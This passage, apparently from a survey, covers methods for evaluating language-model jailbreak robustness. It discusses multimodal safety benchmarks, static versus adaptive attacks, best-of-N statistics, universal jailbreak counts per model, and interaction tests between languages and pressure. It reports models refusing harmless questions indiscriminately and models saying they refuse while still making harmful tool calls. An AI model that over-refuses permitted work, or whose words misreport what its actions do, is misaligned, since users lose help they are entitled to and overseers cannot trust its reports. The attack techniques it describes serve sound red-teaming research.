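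The compliance rates for harmful pictures probably overstate the danger, because the judge recorded only whether the model refused or complied. A model that mistook a violent scene for a sports match and listed the rules would count as complying. A picture can also leave out the part of the request that made it harmful.

A separate condition paired the harmful pictures with unrelated harmless questions. The models refused 3.5–41.6% of these questions, compared with 0.9–6.1% of the same kind of question without a picture, so part of their caution about harmful pictures was indiscriminate.

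*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark for models that both read and generate images. It sorts picture questions by where the harm lies. The model JanusFlow replied safely to 50.5% of questions in which both the words and the picture were harmful, but to only 19.3% of those in which only the picture was. Peng and colleagues infer that harmful words trigger what remains of the models' safety training better than harmful pictures do.

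That explanation is plausible and fits the results from Li and colleagues, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The groups contain different requests from different sources. Emu3, another of the models, was safe on 24.9% of questions with harmful words and a harmless picture, nearly as low as its 22.1% for harmful pictures alone. If harmful words were enough to trigger safe behavior, the first figure should have been much higher.

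Chameleon, by contrast, scored at least 98.9% in all four groups, which would make it the safest model in the test, but it did so by refusing 93–99% of the questions. On a separate benchmark of ordinary picture questions, its accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 49–88% for the other models. Either it refuses pictures indiscriminately, as Peng and colleagues conclude, or it understands them poorly, and neither problem would be apparent from the safety score alone.

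### When only the combination is harmful

Uni-SafeBench also includes questions whose harm depends on combining the words with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied safely to 92.4% of them but refused only 0.6%. Many of the safe replies may have been warnings, which suit a question like the one about bleach better than a refusal. But a bland reply from a model that missed the danger could also count as safe, so researchers using this score especially need to check what the model understood.

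*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three-turn dialogues about a photograph. Each dialogue has a safe and an unsafe version, which share the picture and most of the wording but differ in what the user intends. The model also answers multiple-choice questions about that intention.

In unsafe dialogues that escalated gradually, LLaVA-1.6-7B identified the right intention 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. It was right 81.3% of the time in the safe versions, which suggests that it usually chose a benign intention. Its poor safety score of 2.48 out of 5 is therefore better evidence of failure to recognize harmful intent than of willingness to help with harm. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 82.7% of the unsafe intentions and scored 4.32 on safety.

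Every dialogue also has a text-only version, in which a description of the scene replaces the photograph. Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on three models. Llama-3.2-90B and Claude Opus 4.5 handled unsafe dialogues more cautiously with the photograph, while LLaVA showed no consistent pattern. Claude was also less helpful with the photograph in one group of safe dialogues.

The description highlights the details that matter for safety, which should have made the text version easier to handle safely. The two larger models' extra caution with photographs may therefore be partly a response to the presence of an image. Adding a condition with a blank picture would help test this. By contrast, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most of its eight models, including GPT-5, gave default refusals more often to text-only prompts than to prompts with images.

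### Extending text categories to images

In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tried to extend its categories for text attacks to models that read images. It divided attacks on these models by whether they alter the text, the image or both. Attacks that alter only the text kept their three existing categories, and each category also gained image versions. For encoding, these include harmful words drawn or hidden in a picture; for templates, pictures of characters or authority figures that set up a role play; and for optimization, small computed changes to a picture that people usually can't see.

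MLCommons gave other attacks their own categories because they had no text counterpart. An attacker can edit misleading content into an otherwise harmless picture, or split an attack between the picture and the words so that it depends on both.

The four families that Maple and colleagues introduced in version 0.7 would also carry over unevenly. A misspelling survives in a photograph of the text, but a letter swapped for an identical-looking one from another alphabet does not, because a picture captures the letters' shapes but not their character codes. Categories based on the order of a prompt's parts need a new rule, since a picture has a layout instead of a sequence.

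The requests differed too. In version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 models on 1,200 text prompts in 12 hazard categories, and five models on 400 prompts that paired text with images in five categories. The paired prompts were harmful only when text and image were combined, so even without attacks, the two tests did not contain the same requests. A difference in scores could therefore come from the prompts, the hazards or the models as easily as from the modality.

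MLCommons (2026) listed text-plus-image testing as future work when it announced version 0.7. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 0.7 categories and tests only text, explaining that attacks involving images need different assumptions about access and different evaluation protocols. That is a sound reason to wait, but a claim of coverage under version 1.0 does not apply to images or speech.

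### A separate axis for the channel

Taxonomies can reasonably treat modality as another level of surface form. A sentence in a photograph is still the same sentence, and the model has to decode it much as it decodes a cipher. In MUSE, the channel mattered little for most models, so a separate axis for modality might seem excessive.

Modality is more useful as its own axis than as part of surface form, even if its effect turns out to be small, because channel and language can vary independently. A manager can type, photograph or speak the same request in Hindi or in English. If "image" and "Hindi" were levels of one axis, a tester would have to choose between them, as FAR.AI's limit of one transform per prompt already requires. Surface form also describes how someone writes a request, including script and spelling, which speech doesn't have.

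The levels of the modality axis should be typed text, text in an image, speech and video, all carrying the same words. A blank or irrelevant picture carries no part of the request, so the tester should record it under conversational context. Harmful pictures and harmful combinations of pictures and words need their own sets of requests and are not levels on this axis. Each of these requests needs a harmless match that uses the same picture or the same words.

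## Placing optimized adversarial inputs in the scheme

A tester can write every version of a request before seeing any replies, or send one version and keep revising it based on the replies until the model gives a harmful answer. A prompt found the second way is an optimized input. Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it repeatedly queries the target model and adapts to the results, and static otherwise. Using a language model to write the prompts doesn't make a method dynamic if that model doesn't receive the target's replies. A scripted follow-up is also static, because the tester sends it regardless of the target's answer.

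### An average and a worst case

Suppose a tester writes 100 versions of the hiring request, and the assistant sets the filter for one of them. The average failure rate is 1%, but the worst case is a failure. If S is the set of versions, and h(T(x)) is 1 when version T(x) gets a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then

average = (1/|S|) · Σ h(T(x)), worst case = max h(T(x))

with both taken over all versions in S. A static test estimates the average. A search aims at the maximum, usually over far more versions than anyone could list. It can prove that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful search leaves open whether a longer or better one would have succeeded.

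*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes a standard between the two, under which a model must respond correctly to at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the variations. The hiring assistant would pass with ρ at 5% and fail with ρ at 0.5%.

A defense can perform much worse in the worst case than on average. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their searches to 12 published defenses and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap for prompt injection. On one small open model, the strongest static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time, averaged across defenses, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The adaptive attacks ran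 on only 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, which may inflate the 41.8% figure.

### What repeated tries add

Part of a search's advantage is that it gets more tries. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Repeating a plain harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 such requests to Llama 2-7B. By their stricter grader, none got a harmful answer when the model replied once to each, but 50% got at least one when it replied 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each plain request from the same model, at a setting that makes replies very random, and reached 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries, although with a different grader. A search for adversarial prompts therefore needs a baseline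 that repeats the plain request the same number of times.

The 63% figure assumes that tries are independent and that every request has the same chance of success. The table shows what happens when the average success rate per try stays at 1% but these assumptions don't hold.

| Where the 1% comes from | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance, and tries are independent | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
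| A few requests have a high chance and most have almost none | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| Every try repeats the outcome of the first | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row uses a formula from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that tries on the same request are independent. The share of requests with at least one success in N tries is then

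1 − Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The row sets α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. Growth is slower than in the first row because the vulnerable requests fail early, and further tries go to requests that almost never fail. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in real data. The chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially for any single prompt, but the average over prompts can improve much more slowly.

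A tester can't calculate the success rate over 100 tries from the average success rate on one. Feng and colleagues instead made 100 tries per request and used the pattern of successes to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler prediction method. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of tries. In one of their comparisons, the method that was worse on a single try was ahead by the fifteenth.

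Near-duplicate prompts move results toward the bottom row, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak. If n successful prompts count equally, and each pair shares a fraction r of its distinguishing building blocks, their correction reduces to

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With an overlap of 10%, 100 prompts are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. This adjustment is rough because prompts that share building blocks don't always fail together.

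Feedback from failed tries can make later tries more likely to succeed. Let p_t be the chance that try t succeeds when all earlier tries have failed. The chance of at least one success within N tries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). If feedback raises p_t by one point per try, from 1% to 10%, the chance of success within ten tries is about 43%, compared with about 10% if p_t stays at 1%.

However, some successes in a dynamic test do not come from feedback. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran a three-round search against Claude models. More than half of the successes against Claude Fable 5 came in the first round, when the attacking model presumably had no replies to learn from.

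### FAR.AI's static tests

Timm and colleagues tested commercial models in June and July 2026 with only static methods, because dynamic methods require a separate search for every case and would have cost too much. They acknowledge that dynamic methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

They built two pools of prompts from FAR.AI's building blocks. One held 1,000 combinations drawn at random from a space far too large to test in full, and the other held 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set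 of 72. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

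The differences between developers are too large to be due to chance. If none of 1,000 combinations drawn at random from a space works, the true share of working combinations in that space could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% confidence bound). That bound is slightly too low, because the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human check. It also doesn't cover combinations outside the space, or jailbreaks that work on half of the requests in a domain but not three-quarters.

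### Static results as a stand-in for search

Timm and colleagues also compared the average success rates of the random and expert pools for each model and domain. Across ten pairs of model and domain, the two rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. They conclude that the expert strengthened attacks on weak points that random sampling had already exposed.

This is useful evidence that a tester without expert help can find where a vulnerable model is weakest. It doesn't show that static tests predict the results of a dynamic search, because both pools were static. The pools also shared building blocks, requests and graders, which made agreement between them more likely.

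The ten pairs come from only two models, Grok and Gemini. If every Grok domain had ranked above every Gemini domain in both pools, the correlation would average about 0.76 even if the domains were in random order within each model. The correlation also leaves out the two models with no universal jailbreaks, and testers most need a substitute for search on models like these. Finally, a rank correlation ignores the size of the rates, which were much higher in the expert pool.

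Two other studies compare static prompts with searches. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gave fixed templates and two kinds of search ten tries each on nine small open models. Calculated from the published success rates, the rank correlation between the templates and each kind of search is about 0.9. That is encouraging, but the models range from one with no safety training to well-defended ones, so a rough ordering is easy to get right.

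The templates were much less informative than the two searches about how extra safety training affected Qwen3-4B. The templates' success rate barely moved, from 86% to 83%. The success rate of one search fell from 98% to 75%, while that of the other, which used the model's internals, rose from 36% to 67%.

Franco's study compares search with a single rewrite of the request's framing, a method that is static by FAR.AI's definition. The table gives the share of 7,826 harmful requests that received a harmful answer, confirmed by at least four of five grading models.

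| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot reframing | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search with feedback | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but under reframing the highest rate is 18 times the lowest, while under search it is less than twice the lowest. A tester who relied on reframing would greatly overestimate how much safer Fable 5 is against a persistent attacker. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two, so its exact rates are less comparable with theirs. Fable 5's 5.0% rate under search is compatible with FAR.AI's zero result for universal jailbreaks, because a search can tailor a prompt to one request, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most of a domain.

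Static tests are therefore reasonable for finding weak areas and ranking models that differ widely, but poor for estimating how often a search would succeed or for concluding that one would fail.

### A sixth axis, a separate dimension or another subject

The argument for making optimization a sixth axis is that it affects results and testers often leave it out. Franco lists adaptive search as a family of attack alongside persuasion and obfuscation, and a tester could define levels from "no search" to "search using the model's internals". However, such an axis would describe how the prompt was produced, which does not change the text the model receives.

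A taxonomy could instead treat optimized inputs as outside the study of generalization. A generalization test usually gives every model the same inputs, chosen in advance, whereas an adversarial search produces different inputs for each model. The result of a search therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. Some optimized inputs are also strings that no ordinary user would type, so a model's failure on them reveals little about how it would behave with Hindi speakers or people who attach long documents.

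Optimized adversarial inputs have a place in the scheme. The correct response to an optimized version of a harmful request is still to withhold help, so the condition for a covariate shift holds. Hupkes and colleagues include adversarially constructed data in their taxonomy of generalization research, recording it under the source of a shift, separately from its type.

That separation suits safety tests too. A search can act on any of the five axes, for example by trying many languages, stories or earlier conversations, so optimization works best as a separate dimension. The prompt keeps its ordinary levels, such as Hindi and role play, and the separate dimension records whether the tester fixed the prompt in advance or found it by search and, if by search, against which model.

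Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized inputs on one model and sent them unchanged to Qwen3-8B, where 15% succeeded. This was a static test for Qwen3-8B, but the prompts were not a representative sample, because a search had selected them for success on the first model. Averaging their results with those from ordinary translations would give a rate that estimates neither typical failure nor the worst case.

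### What to report

Any result that involves search should state the budget, the feedback used and the statistic.

The budget is the number of replies the target model may give for each request, plus the stopping rule. *Fair ASR* (2026) plots the success rate at every budget up to a shared limit, so readers can compare methods at the same budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the budgets before the test so that testers can't pick a favorable one afterwards. The report should also include computation, because some tries require more than others. To reach a 50% success rate on one model, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed about 20 times as much computation with the search that used the model's internals as with templates.

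Nasr and colleagues classify attackers by the feedback they get, which can be the model's internals, its output probabilities, or only its final text. A static test uses none of these. Studies should also report whether the grader that guided the search decided the final score, since a search can exploit a grader's mistakes. Even an accurate grader needs checking when it reads many replies. A grader with a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the figure for FAR.AI's graders, would flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 90% of the time if its errors were independent.

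The statistic might be the average success rate of a single try, the share of requests with at least one success, or the budget needed to reach a given success rate. For example, a tester using only text replies as feedback might report that 12% of 200 Hindi requests received a harmful answer within 100 tries. The tester might compare this with 5% when repeating each unmodified request 100 times and 0.3% for a single try.

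## Testing whether the axes act independently

An assistant might set the hiring filter slightly more often when the manager writes in Hindi, and also when the manager claims a director's approval. A tester who has measured each effect separately still has to decide whether to test the two changes together. If the axes act independently, the separate results predict the combined one, and the tester can skip many combinations. If they interact, a model that does well on both separate tests may still fail often when the changes are combined.

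### The four cells

A test of two changes needs four cells. In the table, p is the attack success rate. The first subscript is 1 if the request is in Hindi, and the second is 1 if the manager claims approval. The percentages are invented.

| | No approval claimed | Approval claimed |
|---|---|---|
| English | p₀₀ = 1% | p₀₁ = 5% |
| Hindi | p₁₀ = 4% | p₁₁ = 12% |

On its own, Hindi adds 3 percentage points and the claim adds 4. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of both together differs from what these separate effects predict. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the formula in percentage points:

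interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The interaction here is 12 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 4 points. Calculating it requires all four cells. The earlier comparison had only three (plain, template-only and encoded prompts), so it can't show whether the template and the characters interact.

A main effect is the average effect of a change over all settings of the other factors. For Hindi it is ½[(4 − 1) + (12 − 5)] = 5 points, and for the claim it is 6. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses the same method for three parts of a harmful request, averaging each part's effect over the four settings of the other two.

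A prediction of the combined rate has to use the effect of each change measured alone, because main effects already include the combined rate. In a test with four cells, adding both main effects to the plain rate always gives the combined rate (here 1 + 5 + 6 = 12), however large the interaction is. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) bases its prediction on effects measured alone, for three changes to programming prompts. With three changes, though, the difference between the actual and predicted results mixes the three pairwise interactions with any further effect of combining all three.

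### Percentage points or odds

The prediction also depends on the scale. If percentage points add, the two changes together should give 1 + 3 + 4 = 8%. Many researchers instead use odds, which are p / (1 − p). Hindi raises the odds from 1/99 to 4/96, a factor of 4.1, and the claim raises them to 5/95, a factor of 5.2. If these factors multiply, the combined odds are about 21.5 times the plain odds, or a rate of about 18%.

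| Scale | Rule for no interaction | Predicted rate | Interaction if the measured rate is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Differences add | 8% | +4 points (positive) |
| Risk ratios | Ratios of rates multiply | 20% | 0.60 (negative) |
| Odds ratios | Ratios of odds multiply | 18% | 0.63 (negative) |

On the two ratio scales, a value of 1 means no interaction. A measured rate of 12% is therefore a positive interaction in percentage points and a negative one in odds. Depending on the scale, a tester could report that the changes reinforce each other or that they partly cancel, without making an arithmetic error. *Power for tests of interaction* describes this intermediate case as greater than additive but less than multiplicative.

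It isn't possible to avoid the problem by finding two effective changes that are independent on every scale. If percentage points add exactly, then

p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = −(p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀)

The left side is zero only if risk ratios multiply, and the right side is zero only if one of the changes has no effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states more generally that when two factors both affect an outcome, the size of one factor's effect varies with the other factor on at least one of the two scales.

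Some interactions appear on every scale. Suppose Hindi raises the rate from 1% to 4% without the claim but lowers it from 5% to 3% with the claim, perhaps because the model misunderstands the longer Hindi message. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects add. A reversal like this one is never removable, because no change of scale can turn a rise and a fall into the same effect. It is therefore stronger evidence that two axes are entangled than an interaction that disappears on another scale.

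The choice of scale should depend on the question. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, notes that researchers generally prefer the additive scale for public health, where the number of extra cases matters, and argues for a multiplicative scale when risk factors act at successive stages. Both situations occur in safety testing. A developer who wants to know how many more harmful actions to expect should use percentage points. But suppose a request must pass an input filter before reaching the model, and translation affects only the filter while claimed approval affects only the model. The chances at the two stages multiply, so the changes would interact in percentage points even though they act on separate safeguards.

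#### The 2023 MultiJail result

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with all four cells. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. The researchers sent every version both alone and with a published jailbreak instruction, which stayed in English. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, averaged over the nine languages, and the interactions calculated from those shares.

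| Model | English | Other languages | English, with instruction | Other languages, with instruction | Interaction in points | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 10.19% | 72.06% | 80.92% | −0.70 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 5.96% | 28.25% | 40.71% | +7.45 | 0.26 |

Deng and colleagues concluded that other languages made the instruction more harmful, and also suggested that the instruction dominated the model's decision and left less room for language to matter. For GPT-4, the first description fits the change in percentage points, and the second fits the change in odds. Switching from English to other languages added 5.0 points without the instruction and 12.5 with it, but multiplied the odds by 6.6 without the instruction and by only 1.7 with it.

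The odds figures are fragile because the plain English rates come from only two unsafe replies for ChatGPT and three for GPT-4. Both models are also long out of date. The result is still a useful warning about the word "compound", which researchers sometimes use without naming a scale. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) tested changes of prompt structure and language together and reports that the two did not compound, but it doesn't name a scale. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) does, modeling the interaction of model, modality and language in log odds.

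### Lumen-bench

Lumen-bench includes every combination of its 108 requests, five languages, six pressure conditions and two system prompts. Bonás and colleagues ran all 6,480 cases once on each of 30 models, for a total of 194,400 trials. A language model judged whether the tool calls carried out the harm. Its harmful and non-harmful labels matched one author's on 89% of 83 Portuguese cases, and nobody checked the other languages in this way.

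#### System prompt and language

The system prompt had by far the largest effect. Models took harmful actions in 2.76% of trials when it included instructions to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and in 13.64% when it didn't. In a logistic regression, removing the instructions multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.47 (95% confidence interval 6.54 to 20.10).

The two overall rates give an odds ratio of only about 5.6. The regression gives a higher figure, 11.47, because it compares conditions within each model, whereas pooling models with very different rates pulls an odds ratio toward 1. The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that the system prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor in every language and under every kind of pressure. Its odds ratio therefore can't be evidence that the effect is constant across those conditions.

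For languages, the researchers compared each model's harmful-action rate in another language with its own rate in English. The table shows how many models had a higher, lower or equal rate in the other language. The p-values are adjusted for the four comparisons under each prompt, and values below 0.05 count as support for a higher rate. The average gaps come from the 28 models with complete results.

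| Language | Ethical prompt: higher / lower / same | Average gap (points) | p | Neutral prompt: higher / lower / same | Average gap (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | +1.96 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 / 4 | +3.97 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | +0.44 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 / 6 | +2.00 | 0.176 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | +0.63 | 0.367 | 22 / 4 / 4 | +3.49 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | −0.19 | 0.459 | 19 / 7 / 4 | −0.24 | 0.159 |

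The average Portuguese gap grew from 0.44 to 2.00 points under the neutral prompt, although the p-values alone might suggest that the prompt removed it. The gap's direction also varied more across models. Testing for an interaction between language and system prompt requires comparing the gaps themselves, and Bonás and colleagues don't report such a test.

Averages can also hide large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi trials under the ethical prompt, while 12 other models each had the same rate in both languages.

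#### Language and pressure

Bonás and colleagues tested whether language and social pressure interact. For each model, they calculated how much a pressure sentence changed the harmful-action rate in a language such as Hindi, then subtracted the change that the same kind of pressure caused in English. Five kinds of pressure and four non-English languages give 20 contrasts under each system prompt.

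Without correction, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average. The researchers used Holm's method, which sorts the p-values and applies the strictest threshold to the smallest. Five of the 40 contrasts had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, but none was significant after correction. The largest contrast was 1.82 points under the neutral prompt and 1.48 under the ethical one.

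This is evidence against large interactions on average, but it doesn't rule out small ones. Under the neutral prompt, 18 of the 20 contrasts were positive, with a mean of about 0.8 points. Pressure may work slightly better outside English, but the pattern could also be chance, because all 20 contrasts subtract the same English results and an unusually weak response to pressure in English would raise most of them.

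The contrasts are also in percentage points only, and the choice of scale can matter. In the same data, the interaction between the system prompt and a claim of prior approval is positive in percentage points but negative in odds, as in the invented example. The claim raised the harmful-action rate from 2.35% to 3.79% under the ethical prompt and from 12.27% to 15.10% under the neutral prompt. The increase was 1.39 points larger under the neutral prompt, but the claim multiplied the odds by only 1.27 there, compared with 1.64 under the ethical prompt.

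#### Refusals that accompany harmful calls

The outcome a tester measures can also create or hide an interaction. In 8.57% of the 16,822 trials with substantive tool calls, the model refused or objected in words while making a harmful call. Two other language models gave similar figures on a shared sample, from 6.92% to 8.24%. The human labels imply a share of 12.89%, with an interval of 4.89% to 24.08%. When the researchers replayed the stored calls in a simulated company, the calls changed its records or settings in 69% of these cases, despite the refusal or objection.

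In Mandarin, this share was 40.0% under the ethical prompt and 10.3% under the neutral one. In Spanish, it was about 3% under both. A tester who scored only the text would count many of the Mandarin cases as refusals and might report that the ethical prompt works especially well in Mandarin. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, accounts for 218 of the 268 Mandarin cases under the ethical prompt, so the pattern may not generalize to other models.

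### What near-zero rates hide

Three of the 30 models took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 trials, and 11 others did so in less than 1%. Five models account for about 70% of all the harmful actions, so the conclusion that language and pressure hardly interact rests mostly on the weaker models. When all four of a model's rates are zero, the contrast in percentage points is zero and the ratio of odds ratios is undefined, but neither result is evidence that the axes are independent.

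Each cell (a combination of language, pressure and system prompt) contains only 108 requests per model, so the lowest nonzero failure rate that can be observed in a cell is 0.9%. A cell with no failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% (the 95% upper bound, treating requests as independent draws). Suppose two shifts each raise a model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, and both together raise it to 1.6%. Their effects multiply, making the combination 16 times as risky as the plain request, but the combined rate is only 0.9 points higher than it would be if the two increases added. Most tests with 108 requests per cell would miss that difference.

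A model can also take no harmful actions because it is unable or reluctant to use the tools. Bonás and colleagues gave each model 110 trials with harmless tasks that needed the same kinds of operation. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Neither took a harmful action on the matched harmful requests, but Gemini's result is better evidence of safe judgment.

A very high refusal rate also leaves almost no room for an interaction between axes. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each of 190 harmful requests into the instruction to the assistant and the harmful operation, and put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4–99.5% of requests in all nine language combinations.

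Only one of the eight interactions tested on two models remained significant after correction, and it was on DeepSeek. Putting the operation in Spanish lowered refusals by 6.3 points on average, but putting both parts of the prompt in Spanish lowered them by 4.7 points less than the separate effects predict. The matching result for harmful answers was not significant. Both changes are on the language axis, so the result is better evidence about mixing languages within a prompt than about independence between axes.

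### Changes that erase each other

Lumen-bench adds a pressure sentence to an intact request, so both changes reach the model. A rewriting procedure doesn't guarantee this. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) reports a test of 12 text transformations in all 132 ordered pairs. A language model applied one transformation to each of 520 harmful prompts and then applied another to the result. The tested models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model, all of which are now old.

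The researchers used classifiers to check whether both changes were still recognizable in the final prompt. The classifiers were right about 92% of the time on 266 hand-labeled prompts. On DeepSeek, the median pair kept both changes in 134 of 520 prompts, or 26%. The order of the changes mattered. Pairs that began by altering the format of the text often lost the second change, while pairs that began by adding misleading claims or arguments kept both more reliably.

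Most pairs of changes did no better than the stronger change alone. Depending on the model, 5–14% of pairs kept both changes often enough to count and also beat each change alone, but no pair did so on all three models. Many apparent gains came from one effective change and appeared only when the pair was compared with the weaker one.

Bugnot and colleagues tested whether a pair succeeds more often than its stronger part, which is what an attacker would want to know. The four-cell contrast instead tests whether the pair's success rate differs from the additive prediction. If unaltered requests succeeded 1% of the time and the two parts succeeded 4% and 5% of the time separately, a pair that reached 6% would pass Bugnot and colleagues' test but fall 2 points short of the additive prediction. They don't report the success rate for unaltered requests, so readers can't calculate the interactions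 from their figures.

Two further choices affect the share of successful pairs. They dropped pairs that kept both changes in fewer prompts than the median pair, so about half the pairs could not succeed whatever the model did. They also calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts that kept both changes, but calculated the rates for single changes on all 520 prompts. If the prompts that kept both changes were easier or harder than average, the comparison is biased.

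The erased changes are errors in constructing the prompts, not interactions in the model, because they happen before the model under test reads anything. A tester who sent all 520 prompts without checking them might report that two axes cancel each other out when one of the changes was missing from the prompt.

### Running the test

The following procedure applies to any two axes:

1. Name the scale before running the test. Percentage points suit questions about how many more failures to expect, and ratios suit questions about successive safeguards. If the scale is chosen afterwards, a tester can often choose the sign of the interaction too.

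2. Write all four versions of every request. Build each combined version from the plain one, and apply the changes in a way that keeps both. If the order could matter, as when a story is added before or after translation, either fix the order and report it or test both orders.

3. Check that both changes are present in the combined version, that the harm is the same in all four versions and that the model understands each one. If a version fails, drop the request from all four cells. Zhou and colleagues did this and kept 190 of 300 requests. The rule keeps the comparison fair but can change the sample, and theirs lost every request about copyright.

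4. Run the four cells with the same number of attempts and the same judge, and add matched harmless requests to calculate the harm gap in each cell.

5. Calculate the contrast within each request and model. Replies to versions of the same request tend to resemble each other, so *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which crosses languages with cues that a prompt is a test, groups them by original prompt in its regression. Correct for the number of contrasts.

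6. Report the four rates along with the interaction and its confidence interval. Readers can then recalculate it on another scale and see whether any rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a single effect. Walter and Belo note that medical trials with this design are often too small to detect interactions. In the invented example, a study with independent samples would need about 280 requests per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect of claimed approval alone. It would need about 1,000 per cell for the same chance of detecting the 4-point interaction, and about 5,700 for the negative interaction in odds. Most of the uncertainty in odds comes from the plain cell, where a 1% rate yields few failures, so adding plain requests helps most. Using the same requests in every cell can reduce the number needed.

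Testers with smaller budgets can still run the four cells for the few combinations they expect users to send most often. They should report a nonsignificant result as an interval, such as "between −3 and +5 points", because it doesn't show that the axes are independent.

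## Whether models represent the axes separately

Refusal rates can show that a model fails on two axes, but not whether both failures have the same cause. A model might answer a harmful request in Hindi because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, yet answer the same request inside a role play despite representing it as harmful. If a single fault caused both failures, safety training on one axis should help on the other, and testers might need fewer axes. Researchers look for shared faults by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt.

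### Directions inside a model

These numbers are called activations. The model produces a long list of them for every token at every layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B each list has 4,096 entries. To find where a model registers harm, researchers usually run it on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

r = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(zⱼ)

Here, h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, the x's are n harmful prompts, and the z's are m harmless prompts. The result r is called the difference-of-means direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point along r. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that one such direction controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. Strengthening it made a model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model answer harmful ones.

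Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Real activations are less evenly spread, so a tester should measure the baseline with unrelated directions in the same model.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the axes share one mechanism | If each axis has its own |
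|---|---|---|
| Similarity: fit a direction on each axis | The directions are nearly parallel | The directions are no more alike than unrelated ones |
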